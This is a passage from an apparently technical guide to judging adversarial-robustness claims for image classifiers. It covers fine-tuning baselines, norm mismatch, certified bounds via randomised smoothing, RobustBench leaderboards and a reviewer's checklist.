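| Adversarial full fine-tuning minus inherited classifier | The total gain, from all causes | – |

Adversarial full fine-tuning scores 49 points higher in robust accuracy than clean full fine-tuning, and a paper that compared only these two would report a 49-point gain. But adversarial full fine-tuning scores only 2 points higher than a clean head, and lower than an adversarial head. Most of the 49 points come from avoiding the damage that clean full fine-tuning does to the features.

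With equal compute, a clean run can train for more epochs than an adversarial one, because each adversarial update takes much more computation. Each run should keep its best checkpoint on validation images, or the extra epochs could make a clean baseline look worse than it is. Clean and adversarial training should also get equal compute for tuning.

Adversarial training from random weights also shows how much the pretraining helped. Continuing the original pretraining for as long as the second stage would show whether the model just needed more training. Rob-GAN's published results don't include this longer pretraining run, which is one reason its gain is hard to interpret.

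### Other norms and natural changes

A gain under one norm may not carry over to another. One wide ResNet adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks scores 70.69% under ℓ∞ attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 69.78% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The same architecture trained for ℓ2 attacks reaches 84.97% on the ℓ2 test. A modified version of the ℓ∞ network gained 0.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks but lost 1.1 under ℓ2. The apparent jump in DAT's ConvNeXt-L result came from a change of norm. Rob-GAN uses a different pixel scale, so its budgets need converting.

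Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models across several kinds of perturbation and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness. An average can therefore hide a serious weakness, which an attacker would exploit by choosing the perturbation that works best.

Robust models often have lower clean accuracy as well. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 76.52% clean accuracy, while a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues has 64.02%. Robust models can also be less accurate when images change in natural ways. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across the full set of corruptions, so its effect depends on which changes the classifier is likely to encounter.

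### Measured and certified robustness

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images proven to stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget, is a lower bound. If a classifier has 40% certified accuracy and 60% measured robust accuracy for the same norm and budget, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

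Randomised smoothing is a common way to get certificates. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p > ½ on each noisy copy, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58. In practice, the method estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

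A certificate applies only to its own norm and budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.7 pixel levels, while the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8.

Certification can also work with a pretrained classifier. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi and colleagues use a diffusion model to remove the noise before CLIP classifies the image. This improved CLIP's provable robustness without the original training data. But Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often make predictions much slower or have lower measured robustness than adversarially trained models. Verification software can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established tools.

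### RobustBench's rules and leaders

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular model. It aims to list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, which means the lowest score from a valid attack. To keep the standard test meaningful, it restricts entries to models that generally have nonzero gradients with respect to their input, make predictions without randomness, and use no optimisation loop. It can make exceptions for defences with concrete provable guarantees. The diffusion heads with random noise would break the rule on randomness.

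As of May 2026, these were the leading models in Croce and colleagues' downloadable collection:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

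A small lead in the rankings is weak evidence that a model is more robust. The second-ranked ImageNet model has 59.56% robust accuracy, 0.12 points less than the leader. If the test uses 5,000 images, as in the software's example, the gap is six images.

The listings also help check older claims. MeanSparse modifies a robust model after training, and its developers first reported that it raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. The collection now lists the modified network at 68.94%. All six MeanSparse models in the collection have lower listed robust accuracy than the corresponding unmodified models.

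The gains from robust pretraining hold up better under a stronger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' fine-tuned networks scored 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100 under twenty-step PGD, and they score 54.92% and 28.42% under the stronger attack used in the listings. These lower scores are still 9.1 and 4.1 points above those of the networks trained from scratch under PGD.

### Scores that need no attack

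Strong attacks take a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed faster measures to use alongside them. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Structural Gradient Alignment. It computes one gradient per image, converts the image and the gradient into edge maps, and measures how well the maps match. The idea is that a robust model should be most sensitive around stable structures in the image, such as outlines.

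Across 38 models, the measure agreed with attack-based rankings on 83.72% of pairs without using any known robustness scores. A random ranking would agree on about 50%. The measure ranked 14 image classifiers in 18.2 seconds using ten images per model, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one of them on 1,000 images.

This score is useful for choosing which checkpoints to test properly, but it can't confirm a gain of a few points. It ranks about one pair in six in the wrong order, and it gives neither a robust accuracy nor a guarantee. Training a model to have well-aligned gradients might also raise the score without a matching gain in robustness.

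Talluri's Auto-ART screens models before running a full set of attacks. One of its checks tests whether an attack could still raise the loss by following the gradient, which helps reveal an attack that stopped too early. Another check measures how well the classes separate in feature space. It is about 30 times faster than an attack, but its original validation covered only convolutional networks.

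### A short checklist

1. **Threat model.** Are the norm, budget and pixel scale the same for every model?
2. **Attack strength.** Is there an AutoAttack result, and did anyone try an attack adapted to the model, including perturbations made against the starting model?
3. **Randomness.** If predictions are random, did the attack use EOT with enough draws, and does the paper explain how it scored them?
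4. **Impossible results.** Is any score higher under attack than on the same clean images, or higher under AutoAttack than under one of its own attacks?
5. **Sample size.** How many images did each test use, and is the gain larger than the uncertainty from both the images and the training runs?
6. **Baselines.** Do the results include clean and adversarial heads as well as clean and adversarial full fine-tuning, with equal data, compute and tuning?
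7. **Side effects.** What happened to clean accuracy and to robustness under other norms?
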